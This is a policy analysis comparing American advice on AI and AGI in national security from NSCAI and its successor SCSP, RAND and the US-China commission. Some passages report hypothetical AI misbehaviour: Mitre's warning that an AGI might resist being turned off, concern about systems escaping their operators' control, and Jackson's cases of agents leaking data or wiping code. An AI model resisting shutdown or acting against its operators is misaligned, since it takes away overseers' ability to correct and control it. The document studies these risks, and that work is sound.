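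The claim about cost has a similar problem. SCSP's *AI Governance* (2025), another companion memo, puts the power needs of a next-generation AI data center at one to five gigawatts, comparable to several power plants, and says that environmental reviews for the necessary grid upgrades can take more than three years. SCSP proposed, as part of its solution, building on a military base, where permits are faster. That would not reduce the power a cluster needs, though, and several moonshots would presumably need several clusters or a way to share one. SCSP may have meant that some programs would work on better methods with little hardware, but the only program it described was the one in Washington.

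SCSP was also vague about whether the government should build AGI or buy it. The programs would be for "acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes," and one advantage of the Washington cluster would be ready access to applications. But the podcast notes refer to speeding up AGI development. Buying early access to a company's system would be close to NSCAI's demand that agencies adopt AI faster, while building a rival system would be a much larger departure.

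SCSP measured past American ambition by a $2 billion campaign that DARPA announced in 2018 to develop AI that could reason in context and use common sense, abilities SCSP described as stepping stones toward AGI. NSCAI had also listed common-sense reasoning among the research that might lead to more general AI. SCSP had shifted its focus from funding research toward organizing a national project, and it now expected AGI within a presidential term rather than at an uncertain, distant date.

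### Staff: missing from the AGI memo, present in the others

The AGI memo proposes no academy, reserve corps, fellowships or visas. It was one of a series, however, so the omission alone doesn't show that SCSP had dropped talent, NSCAI's highest priority. The accompanying podcast, SCSP's *Memos to the President* (2025), covered AGI on January 10, then foreign policy, the economy, future technology, intelligence, defense and governance before the end of the month. By March 11, SCSP had added episodes on quantum computing, networks, microelectronics and talent.

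SCSP's *Talent Transition* (2025) revived the commission's two best-known staffing proposals, the U.S. Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists, with page references to the 2021 report. NSCAI had called the reserve the National Digital Reserve Corps, and SCSP called it the National Reserve Digital Corps. SCSP also wanted to remove caps on green cards for exceptional talent, which went further than the commission's call for easier immigration. Its defense memo proposed the academy again and added a Digital Warfare Corps for cyber, electronic and information warfare, a more military purpose than that of NSCAI's similarly named Digital Corps.

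SCSP proposed the academy twice, although it thought the next levels of AGI would arrive within four years and an academy takes years to show results. This is evidence that expecting AGI soon doesn't necessarily make an institution lose interest in slow projects. The talent memo suggests that AI and AGI could open up technical tasks that had required high skills, which would weaken the case for training specialists. SCSP still argued that the government needed a dedicated group of experts to put AI to use and maintain it, and complained that it lacked one "despite years of admitting the problem." SCSP seems to have kept the staffing proposals because nobody had carried them out.

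### Testing, civil liberties and control

NSCAI wanted more capacity for testing and evaluating AI and a senior official for responsible AI in each major agency, but neither is in the AGI, defense, intelligence, governance or talent memo. In the defense memo, SCSP criticized the Pentagon for watching AGI from a distance and dwelling on risks and human supervision. SCSP did propose that AI companies help the government look for weaknesses in AI systems, but it meant adversaries' systems. In the governance memo, it recommended a "minimalist regulatory approach" limited to the most consequential uses of AI, with faster approvals. It wanted regulators to have a framework for identifying those uses, which is different from testing a model before anyone relies on it.

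These five memos also omit civil liberties, which had a whole chapter in the commission's report. Bajraktari wrote in the 2021 *Letter from the Executive Director* that nearly all of the commission's partners agreed on a responsibility to develop and use AI under democratic principles. The governance memo comes closest with an official at the Federal Trade Commission for protecting children online, who would work with companies on voluntary rules. SCSP's *Intelligence Community (IC)* (2025) calls for agencies to collect and share more public and commercial data and to clear away "self-imposed red tape," but does not repeat the commission's privacy safeguards.

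"Dropped" is a fair label for both subjects within these memos. AGI doesn't explain the change well, since more capable systems would, if anything, give the government more reason to test them and oversee their use. The intended readers are a more likely explanation. SCSP was writing for a team it expected to favor fewer rules, and the first page of the governance memo promises to remove bureaucratic barriers.

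The oddest omission from SCSP's AGI memo is value alignment research, the only NSCAI proposal that appears to rest on AGI. All the threats it listed (biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and automated propaganda) come from rival nations, and the memo proposes no preparations for an American system that acts against its operators' intentions. Its one reference to "safe and controllable AGI systems" describes the aim of the institute in Beijing. SCSP did suggest international norms to reduce "global risks," which could include loss of control, but did not specify the risks.

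Some NSCAI proposals are missing from the AGI memo but fall under other topics, so their absence is not evidence that SCSP had abandoned them. Chip manufacturing, for example, fits the microelectronics memo, and talks with China would belong with foreign policy.

### Which proposals depend on AGI

In its intelligence memo, SCSP proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA develop ways to covertly disrupt adversaries' national-security AI. It made the case without mentioning AGI, arguing that AI would almost certainly become an essential tool for national-security decisions during Trump's term, so rivals' tools would be worth disrupting. In the same passage, SCSP asked the NSA to help protect American frontier models, the most advanced ones, against espionage. Both ideas go beyond the commission's main recommendations, but they require only that AI be important and vulnerable,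 so the progress of ordinary AI between 2021 and 2025 is enough to explain them.

The relationship between the Pentagon and AI companies depends more on AGI. In the defense memo, SCSP proposed that the Defense Department bring the leading developers together, help them overcome obstacles to progress, and protect their infrastructure, staff and intellectual property. In return, the companies would help the government use AI on a large scale and be careful about sharing advances with countries that are not allies. This comes closer to addressing nationalization than anything in the AGI memo, because the companies would keep their systems while accepting federal protection and some obligations. SCSP made the proposal because it worried that by 2030 the armed forces might be only the "fourth most powerful entity in America," behind three AI developers. NSCAI had treated companies mainly as suppliers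 the government needed to attract. Treating them as potential rivals in power makes sense only if their products become far more capable than those of 2021.

The defense memo's specific budget request, however, does not depend on expecting AGI. SCSP proposed a technology innovation fund that would begin at 1 percent of the Defense Department's budget and grow every year. The fund would buy AI, software and automation. SCSP justified it by the department's slowness in adopting new technology, which was also NSCAI's complaint.

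The moonshots, the steering committee and the Washington cluster are the memo's proposals most influenced by the prospect of AGI. Most of the defensive measures had precedents, and SCSP could have justified them by the value of existing models.

### SCSP's work since the memo

SCSP does not appear to have published a successor to the AGI memo. In *Winning the AI Race* (July 2025), Bajraktari called the White House's AI Action Plan the administration's most consequential AI policy so far, although the plan does not use the term AGI. SCSP still offered short online courses on AI, AGI and national security with the education company Coursera, according to *The Algorithmic Edge*, a review of its work in 2025. The review also repeats SCSP's call for a public workforce that is fluent in AI.

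The term AGI then became rare in SCSP's titles. The November newsletter titles listed by SCSP (2025) cover shipbuilding, fusion energy and relations with India. SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026) lists more than 90 items from January to July 2026, and none has AGI in its title. Several concern the regulation of frontier AI or the governance of agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. Titles are weak evidence about contents, and an article on frontier AI could make the same argument as the AGI memo in different words. But if SCSP had considered its moonshots urgent, it would probably have named them in a title at some point.

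SCSP's larger projects have moved to other technologies. By October 2026, it was running one commission on robots for manufacturing, which had just released ten preliminary findings, and another on quantum technology. None of the reports on its home page that month had a title about AGI. One of the newest, *The Open Frontier*, has the subtitle "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race." Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy, so judging by the subtitle, the report is about how widely AI is used, not who builds AGI first.

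## RAND on military AI in 2019 and on AGI in 2025 and 2026

RAND's 2019 study of military AI and its later work on AGI are harder to compare than the reports of NSCAI and its successor, because most of the people are different. But Joel Predd, who helped run the RAND center responsible for the 2019 study, co-wrote much of the later work. Edward Geist, a member of the 2019 team, worked with him on *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

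The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, sponsored the 2019 study. RAND says that donors to its AGI center include Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy, and that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

### How the 2019 study worked

The defense policy law that created NSCAI also required the Pentagon's senior AI official to complete a study of AI. In December 2018 the director of the JAIC, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked RAND for an independent assessment in the spirit of that requirement. RAND published the assessment in 2019 as *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues.

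The law called for a study of the department's "competitiveness" in AI, but at a meeting in January 2019 congressional staff asked RAND to examine the department itself and leave out comparisons with rival countries. The staffers said they already had plenty of reports on what AI could do but would welcome some "myth busting." The sponsor also excluded ethics, because the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, was already drafting principles. Given these limits, the study's omission of a race with China is not evidence of what RAND's researchers thought about one.

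The researchers assumed that the department should use AI widely. They asked how ready it was to build or buy AI, test it and keep it running "at scale," meaning across the department and not just in pilot projects. They held 102 interviews: 59 in the Defense Department, 9 elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and 9 at universities. The industry group included technology companies, defense contractors, investment banks and two hospitals. Hospitals interested the team because, like the Pentagon, they had long relied on a mixture of computer systems from different contractors.

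The team also wrote six case studies of the Pentagon's experience with AI and other technologies, and reviewed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public. It assessed the department under six headings: organization, advancement (research and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent.

To set realistic expectations, RAND divided military AI into three overlapping types. Enterprise AI does office work such as managing health records. Mission-support AI includes Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video. Operational AI works in weapons and other systems that face an enemy directly, so information has to move quickly and failure can be disastrous. RAND expected that, with sustained investment from 2019, enterprise AI would be widely used within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and most operational AI after more than ten. It said progress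 could be faster in some digital fields, such as electronic warfare, and warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

AGI comes up in an appendix of AI definitions. A National Science Foundation web page quoted there calls it "a more elusive long-term goal," and a Government Accountability Office report gives fictional examples, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Lieutenant Commander Data in *Star Trek*. None of the study's recommendations mentions AGI.

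### What was wrong with the Pentagon's AI effort

Tarraf and colleagues judged the department "significantly challenged" under all six headings. The main organizational problem was the JAIC's lack of authority. The department had told the JAIC to spread AI throughout the armed forces and coordinate every AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but the JAIC could neither direct that spending nor stop a project that didn't fit the strategy. The strategy had no baselines or metrics, so nobody could measure progress. Many interviewees, inside and outside the department, were unsure what the JAIC was for.

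The department's data were poor. Much of its software dated from a time when storage was scarce, and it kept only what someone needed immediately. The records it did keep were often hard to interpret. In the researchers' example, an Army database might list the number of tanks at a base without indicating whether the figure includes tanks that don't work. Different systems sometimes gave senior officials different values for the same quantity, which made the officials reluctant to trust any of the data.

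The team's concern about testing went beyond the department's own failings, because nobody else had solved the problem either. The methods available in 2019 were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications." Software built for business could also be designed for the wrong goal. A commercial search tool is designed so that most of the results it returns are relevant, but an analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images needs a tool that misses as few launchers as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

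Some interviewees in industry proposed monitoring AI systems in operation as a practical substitute for proving them safe beforehand. The team replied that this assumes operators can detect a fault early enough, manage the consequences, and take the system offline. A military unit in combat may not be able to do any of these things.

The department had no clear way to define or count its AI specialists, and the services put them in different job categories. Industry interviewees reported that AI specialists expect to change roles or employers every two to four years. Military careers are longer and follow set steps.

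### The eleven recommendations of 2019

The study contains four strategic recommendations, which require major institutional change, and seven tactical ones.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Organization (5) | Match the authority and resources of AI offices to their mission; write five-year road maps for the JAIC and for each service's AI office; review AI investments every year or two; hold a regular technical workshop |
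| Testing and adoption (3) | Advance the science and practice of testing AI; put a testing budget in every AI project; connect researchers and developers with the people who will operate the systems |
| Data (2) | Treat data as a critical resource; release selected data sets to AI researchers |
| Talent (1) | Make it easier for specialists to move in and out of the department |

RAND offered two options for strengthening the JAIC. The first would give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably require action by Congress. The second would have the JAIC director chair a council of AI leaders from each service, and each service would strengthen its own central AI office. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported at the time that strengthening the JAIC was the central recommendation and that Congress was certain to consider it for the 2021 defense bill.

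To connect developers and operators, the team suggested that each service create an experimental unit to try out new technology, including AI, from whiteboard concepts to late prototypes. Operators would work out how to fight with a system while engineers were still designing it. A version of this advice appeared again in 2025.

### The five hard problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out five national security problems that AGI might create. A month later, Mitre summarized them for the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He did not predict when it would arrive, but argued that the government should plan for it because it was plausible and its consequences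 would be profound. He asked, for example, what officials would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans in the field.

The first problem Mitre describes is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon." An AGI might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks so well that its owner could launch a cyberattack and leave the enemy unable to respond in kind. Being first would then give the owner a large advantage.

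AGI might also shift the balance of power gradually, as armed forces adopt it. It could change whether it is easier to hide or to find a target, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralize decisions. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it. If that holds for AGI, the 2019 advice about data, testing and staff would do more for American power than reaching AGI a few months before China.

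Mitre also described the danger that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to people with little expertise how to make a dangerous weapon. He acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but thought that AI agents and advances in related fields were making the practical steps easier.

The problem Mitre called "artificial entities" differs most from the concerns of the 2019 study. An AGI might act independently in ways its designers did not intend, and in the extreme case, Mitre warned, its goals might give it a reason to resist being turned off. The 2019 team had also worried about systems that operators could not take offline, but their reason was that a battle might make doing so impractical.

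Mitre's last problem, instability, could arise before anyone has built AGI. If one government believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may build up its forces or attack first, even if the belief is wrong. In 2021 NSCAI had worried that the use of autonomous weapons would cause unintended escalation, while Mitre worried about the competition to develop AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, includes his warning that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. A crash program to obtain a wonder weapon before China, for example, could persuade Chinese leaders that they have little time left to act. Tight restrictions on who may use powerful models could keep them from terrorists but also slow the armed forces in adopting them.

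### A rubric and three actions

Mitre ended his written testimony by offering the five problems as a "rubric" for evaluating how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with the possible emergence of AGI. He proposed no budget, office or law in it. A senator could use the rubric to check what any proposed strategy would do about each problem. The Special Competitive Studies Project's AGI memo, for instance, covers wonder weapons in its options against hostile systems but has no plan for an American AGI that escapes control.

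A rubric like this can expose gaps in a plan, but ranking two plans with different gaps would also require judging which problem is most likely or most serious. Mitre did not make that judgment in his testimony.

Mitre's spoken remarks, in the video of the testimony, were more practical. He urged the government to do three things, which the table compares with the 2019 advice.

| Mitre's advice in 2025 | Closest advice in 2019 | Label |
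|---|---|---|
| Make sure national-security officials understand the current technology | Regular reviews and workshops on the department's own AI projects | Retargeted |
| Look for military uses, with enough computing power and with operators experimenting directly | Experimental units and closer links between developers and operators | Carried over |
| Prepare plans for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough | None | New |

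RAND's advice on understanding AI changed because development had moved to private companies. The 2019 team wanted the Pentagon to keep track of the work of its own laboratories and program offices. Mitre wanted officials to follow the companies because, as he pointed out, the government was not developing this technology.

The precedent share is 2/3 if retargeted items count and 1/3 if they don't, but relabeling one item would move either figure by 33 percentage points. Retention is low, since at most three of the 11 recommendations from 2019 reappear: the investment reviews, the workshop and the links with operators. Mitre did not repeat the advice on testing, data or recruitment, but he was speaking briefly to senators about one subject, so the omissions are weak evidence about RAND's interest in those topics.

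Contingency planning is the clearest addition, and it became a theme of RAND's later work. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) compared AI with the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They wrote that in each case officials could see many of the trends but had failed to plan for where they might lead. They wanted leaders to prepare whether or not those leaders expected AI to advance quickly. This weakens the link between the recommendation and AGI, since planning for sudden technological surprise would have been sensible in 2019 too.

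### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises on AGI crises. According to RAND, they simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. A simulated national security adviser chairs the meeting. Participants receive a scenario, discuss options from their staffs, and agree on what to recommend.

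Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It has two turns:

1. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company says that it has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct support from the government.

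The Chinese program would spend about six times as much in a year as NSCAI wanted the US government to spend on non-defense AI research in 2026. Its deadline is extremely tight, and one of the 2019 case studies gives a reason to doubt a schedule like this. In 1978 the Pentagon official William Perry predicted that Assault Breaker, a set of precision weapons for stopping Soviet tanks, would take five years and a few billion dollars. Most of its planned components never entered service. The case study attributes this to immature technology, unrealistic expectations, and poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force.

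Participants twice faced the same difficulty of judging a technical promise, when they had to decide whether China could plausibly reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had really achieved it. They emphasized that the government needed to understand frontier AI at home and abroad and have enough in-house expertise to make such judgments. This is close to Mitre's first piece of advice and resembles the "myth busting" that congressional staff had requested in 2019, although an error would now have far greater consequences.

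Participants in the exercises also wanted a framework for the government and AI companies to work together as the technology became more powerful. To speed up American progress, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some of their ideas about data went much further than the 2019 study, which had suggested releasing selected Pentagon data sets to researchers and specified that these need not concern critical missions. Participants identified opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing government data is not a new idea, but sharing it with AI companies is a change from the 2019 proposal and carries much more risk.

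Participants agreed less about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favored measures to hold back Chinese AI or accelerate American AI. Those who emphasized safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China that would serve longer-term human security.

Participants' views on whether reaching AGI first gives a country a lasting advantage similarly affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage exists. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant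 by AGI.

### Whether the framing changed the advice

Every participant received a scenario about AGI, yet some wanted to race China and others wanted to reach an understanding with it. Mentioning AGI therefore doesn't lead to one particular policy. If it changes what people recommend, it probably does so through two beliefs that often accompany the term: that the first country to build AGI will keep its lead, and that there is very little time. Someone could write about AGI without holding either belief, or hold both and write only about "frontier AI."

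The exercises cannot establish that these beliefs caused the advice, because participants arrived with their own beliefs and RAND did not assign them at random. Someone who already favored a hard line on China might find a first-mover advantage more convincing for that reason. A third factor, such as a career in intelligence or at an AI company, could explain both the belief and the policy preference. Participants also discussed the scenario together, so their opinions were not independent.

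The six runs also had no comparison group. All of them involved a claimed AGI and a 12-month Chinese program, and the reported results include no runs with the same facts and a less dramatic label. To measure the effect of the framing, researchers could write two versions of the briefing that describe identical capabilities but call the system AGI in one and an advanced model in the other. They could also vary the warning time, for example between one year and ten. They could then assign participants to versions at random and collect their recommendations before any discussion.

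Randomly assigning six whole runs would still provide too little evidence. Suppose three groups received the AGI version and three the plain one, and all three AGI groups recommended a crash program while none of the others did. If the label had no effect and exactly three groups were going to recommend a crash program anyway, this result would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six. A less perfect split would be weaker evidence. Individual recommendations from a few hundred people would be much more informative.

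The exercises offer a list of beliefs to look for when two reports disagree. For example, NSCAI saw no finish line for AI, while its successor's defense memo had one. Based on the pattern RAND observed, that difference should matter more than whether a report uses the term AGI.

### Riding out the race

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller rejected the idea that the United States should organize its strategy around getting to AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argued that an all-out race is itself a serious danger to national security. Such a race depends on expecting the winner to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the same belief that made participants in the Two Moonshots exercises more aggressive.

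Frelinger and Mueller's alternative is mainly for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter the rapidly changing military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. The aim is to deter conflict and avoid disruption to American technological progress. They wanted to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders, and they did not propose to win the race or to slow it down.

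They drew on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still retaliate. Its owner has less reason to fire first in a crisis, and the enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack. By the same reasoning, a country that can withstand a rival's temporary lead in AI doesn't have to panic when it hears that the rival is ahead. It has time to verify the claim, which participants in the exercises badly wanted to do.

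The analogy has limits. Cold War planners knew roughly what a nuclear warhead could do and could protect some of their missiles by hiding them in submarines. Nobody knows in advance what an AGI would be able to attack, so deciding what to protect is harder. Resilience would also fail against a wonder weapon as powerful as the one Mitre described, which leaves its victim unable to retaliate. The Rideout strategy makes most sense if a lead in AGI would be dangerous but not decisive.

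It therefore returns to an older idea of deterrence, though not to anything in RAND's 2019 study. The nearest precedent is NSCAI's argument that people would need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. The proposal to counter an adversary's AI largely applies that argument to more powerful systems. The refusal to make winning the goal is a bigger change from NSCAI's advice.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article on the site where Mitre and Predd publish insights from RAND's AGI initiative, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Responses to AGI can therefore include defensive, cautious proposals as well as the moonshots of January 2025.

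### Resilience to AI accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Jackson applied the idea of resilience to accidents and misuse as well as to rival states. The paper starts from five related competitions identified in earlier RAND work: to develop AGI, adopt AI throughout the economy, dominate the global AI market, gain military and intelligence advantages, and manage the risk of a large-scale disaster. Jackson argued that resilience would help a country in all five.

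Jackson based the argument on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts also depend closely on one another, with little spare time or capacity, the failures spread before operators understand them. Safety devices cannot eliminate these accidents. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act very quickly and on their own, to systems that already have both properties, so he thought the government should expect AI accidents to happen regularly.

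Jackson's examples were mostly small, such as agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. He also cited a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five reported a mature system for governing agents. Jackson treated losses large enough to affect competition between countries as a possibility to prepare for, though none of this evidence shows that they will happen. He described four hypothetical futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. All four assume large benefits from AI and differ in how much damage it causes.

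He measures success by net benefit, which is the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over time. By this measure, a country could reach AGI second and still benefit more. In an invented example, country A gets advanced AI first and gains $100 billion a year from it, but loses $40 billion a year to accidents and misuse. Country B starts three years later with the same gains and loses only $20 billion a year. After *t* years, A has accumulated 60*t* billion dollars and B has accumulated 80(*t* − 3) billion. The totals are equal after 12 years, and B's is larger from then on.

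In this example, each year of delay takes four years to recover. The result also assumes that B can get the same technology and the same annual gains. If A's early lead let it improve its systems faster every year, or prevent B from using AI at all, B might never catch up. Jackson's argument that resilience can beat speed therefore depends, like the exercises and the Rideout strategy, on the unanswered question of how long a first-mover advantage would last. Resilience would save A money either way, so the advice to invest in it is sound even if the claim about overtaking a leader does not hold.

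Jackson drew on civil defense and the preparations for terrorism after September 11, and adapted the "See Something, Say Something" campaign to AI. He wanted individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to act, as well as Washington. These are old tools applied to AI incidents, so they count as retargeted in this report. Some of the same thinking appeared in 2019, when Tarraf and colleagues used the consequences of failure and the chance of recovering from it to separate military applications that were nearly ready from the rest. They were concerned with one system at a time, whereas Jackson was writing about a whole economy.

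Jackson's paper is also closer to the 2019 study than to the AGI memos in its focus on deployment. He wrote that a durable strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them and in what conditions. The 2019 team had spent much of its effort on those conditions, including data, infrastructure, training and tests. AGI makes the potential accidents Jackson described larger, but the agents that companies were already using in 2026 are enough to justify most of his recommendations.

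## The US-China commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional commission, urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission made 32 recommendations and listed this one first among the ten it considered most important. In 2026, Frelinger and Mueller rejected an all-out race to AGI.

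In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, says Congress created the US-China commission to watch both China and the executive branch, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, before it publishes its advice.

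A House task force had invoked the Manhattan Project in its advice on AI in 2020, before USCC did. SCSP's moonshots came two months after USCC's report.

### Earlier advice on China and technology

USCC deals with economic relations with China, so much of its advice concerns what Chinese companies may buy, sell or own. For example, it made a series of proposals on investment screening in 2017, and Congress adopted many of them in a 2018 law. The commission made another proposal in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2025, according to its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025).

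The commission's 2024 report asked Congress to consider keeping China-based investors off the boards of companies in strategic sectors and restricting imports of Chinese humanoid robots, according to MeriTalk. It also asked for federal investment in biotechnology and quantum technology. The proposed AGI program went further than any of these because the government would organize a national effort to obtain a technology nobody had built.

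Calling part of the program "new" again means that it is new relative to NSCAI's 2021 report. USCC may have raised a related idea in its own reports from 2018 to 2023.

### Two old tools for a new purpose

One of the two tools the commission named was "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding, so that the executive branch could sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and agencies need special permission to commit to multiyear purchases. The Pentagon has long used such permission to buy ships and aircraft.

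A long contract helps a supplier that has to spend heavily in advance. A company may hesitate to build a data center for a customer whose budget could disappear next year, but a five-year commitment makes the revenue much safer. The government, however, may have to keep paying or compensate the company for canceling if the chips become outdated or the project fails.

Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. But the Army owned the Manhattan Project's main plants, and companies ran them for it. USCC's recommendation does not specify whether the government would own the AGI, license it or simply be an important customer. SCSP's memo leaves the same question open.

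The other tool was a "DX" rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'. Most rated defense orders have the lower "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. DX orders go ahead of both. In 2007 the Pentagon gave this rating to MRAPs, armored trucks designed to survive roadside bombs, because it needed them quickly in Iraq.

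Suppose a factory can assemble 100 AI processors a month. The AGI project orders 60, other defense programs with DO ratings order 30, and commercial customers order 50. If the project has no rating, the defense programs get their 30 and the project competes with the commercial customers for the other 70. With a DX rating, the project gets all 60, the defense programs still get 30, and the commercial customers get 10.

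A DX rating changes which customers wait, but the factory still produces only 100 processors. In this case, most of those waiting could be AI and cloud companies, including some the government hoped to hire. The commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem," which could cover chips, servers and perhaps electrical equipment. Each order gains less from a DX rating as more orders receive one. US law cannot compel a factory in Taiwan to change its production schedule, although it could affect how an American company distributes the chips made there.

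| Part of the proposal | Closest NSCAI recommendation | What was new | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts | Faster defense purchasing and budgeting | The suppliers and the goal | Retargeted |
| DX rating | None, but the Pentagon already used the tool | Its use for AI in general | Retargeted |
| National program to acquire AGI | More federal spending on AI research | The goal of obtaining one particular capability | New |

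The whole proposal could instead count as a larger version of the research funding NSCAI recommended. But USCC, unlike NSCAI, gave no figure, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a very large effort without establishing its size. The clearest change is in the purpose, since NSCAI saw no finish line in AI and USCC proposed racing to one, AGI.

### How much of the evidence concerned AGI

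The commission heard 59 expert witnesses at six hearings in 2024. None of the hearings had AGI in its title, though it may have come up at the one on current and emerging technologies. The report's introduction mentions AI only in a list of industries China wants to dominate, alongside aviation, batteries and robotics.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report's evidence on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he reported finding only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. He found nothing in the report to support commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI."

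Lovely did find evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI, which he considered a different goal from racing to AGI. China's 2017 AI plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for its AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion by his conversion. He also cited a commercial forecast of a 2030 market worth $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. He concluded that the plan described ordinary industrial growth. His figures are a good argument against citing the 2017 plan as proof of a race to AGI, but a seven-year-old revenue target is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

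Lovely also found that the commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text closely, which matters especially for a proposal to mobilize the country around AI, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

The commissioners may have known more than the public report contains, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. Still, later public testimony counts against Helberg's claim. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI and were not aiming at AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). SCSP had named two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI, but they are evidence of what some Chinese researchers want, not of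 a national crash program.

### The case for acting without proof

Kuiken argued for the program without relying on evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. His reason, given at a hearing on the report, was that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024).

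This is a stronger argument than Helberg's, because intelligence agencies do miss things and a secret program would be hard to detect. Its weakness is that no evidence could count against it. Even finding no sign of a Chinese program would be a reason to race, since China might be hiding one. DeepSeek's release of a powerful model in January 2025 supported Kuiken's warning about surprise by showing that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American ones, but it didn't show that Beijing was running an AGI project.

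Acting on a mistaken assumption can also do harm. Lovely compared the assumption to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, but by then the claim had helped justify a large military buildup. An American AGI program meant to win a race with China might likewise persuade China to start racing.

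In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before China, it could sabotage Chinese projects, campaign for a ban on rival systems, license the technology to China, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thought that a government with no plan for this period had little reason to race. In using the word "perpetual," Kuiken assumes that the winner could make its lead permanent, but the USCC's recommendation includes no plan for doing so.

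### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the commission had misunderstood what it was asking for. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argued that a system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He wrote that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system or reliably give it human goals, and he called an AGI race a "suicide race" because competition would leave no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, to strengthen industry, science, health care and defense.

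Tegmark went too far in accusing the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, because the recommendation makes no claim about control. That omission is still a serious problem. The commission proposes acquiring a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds without any research on controlling it, any tests, or any condition for stopping.

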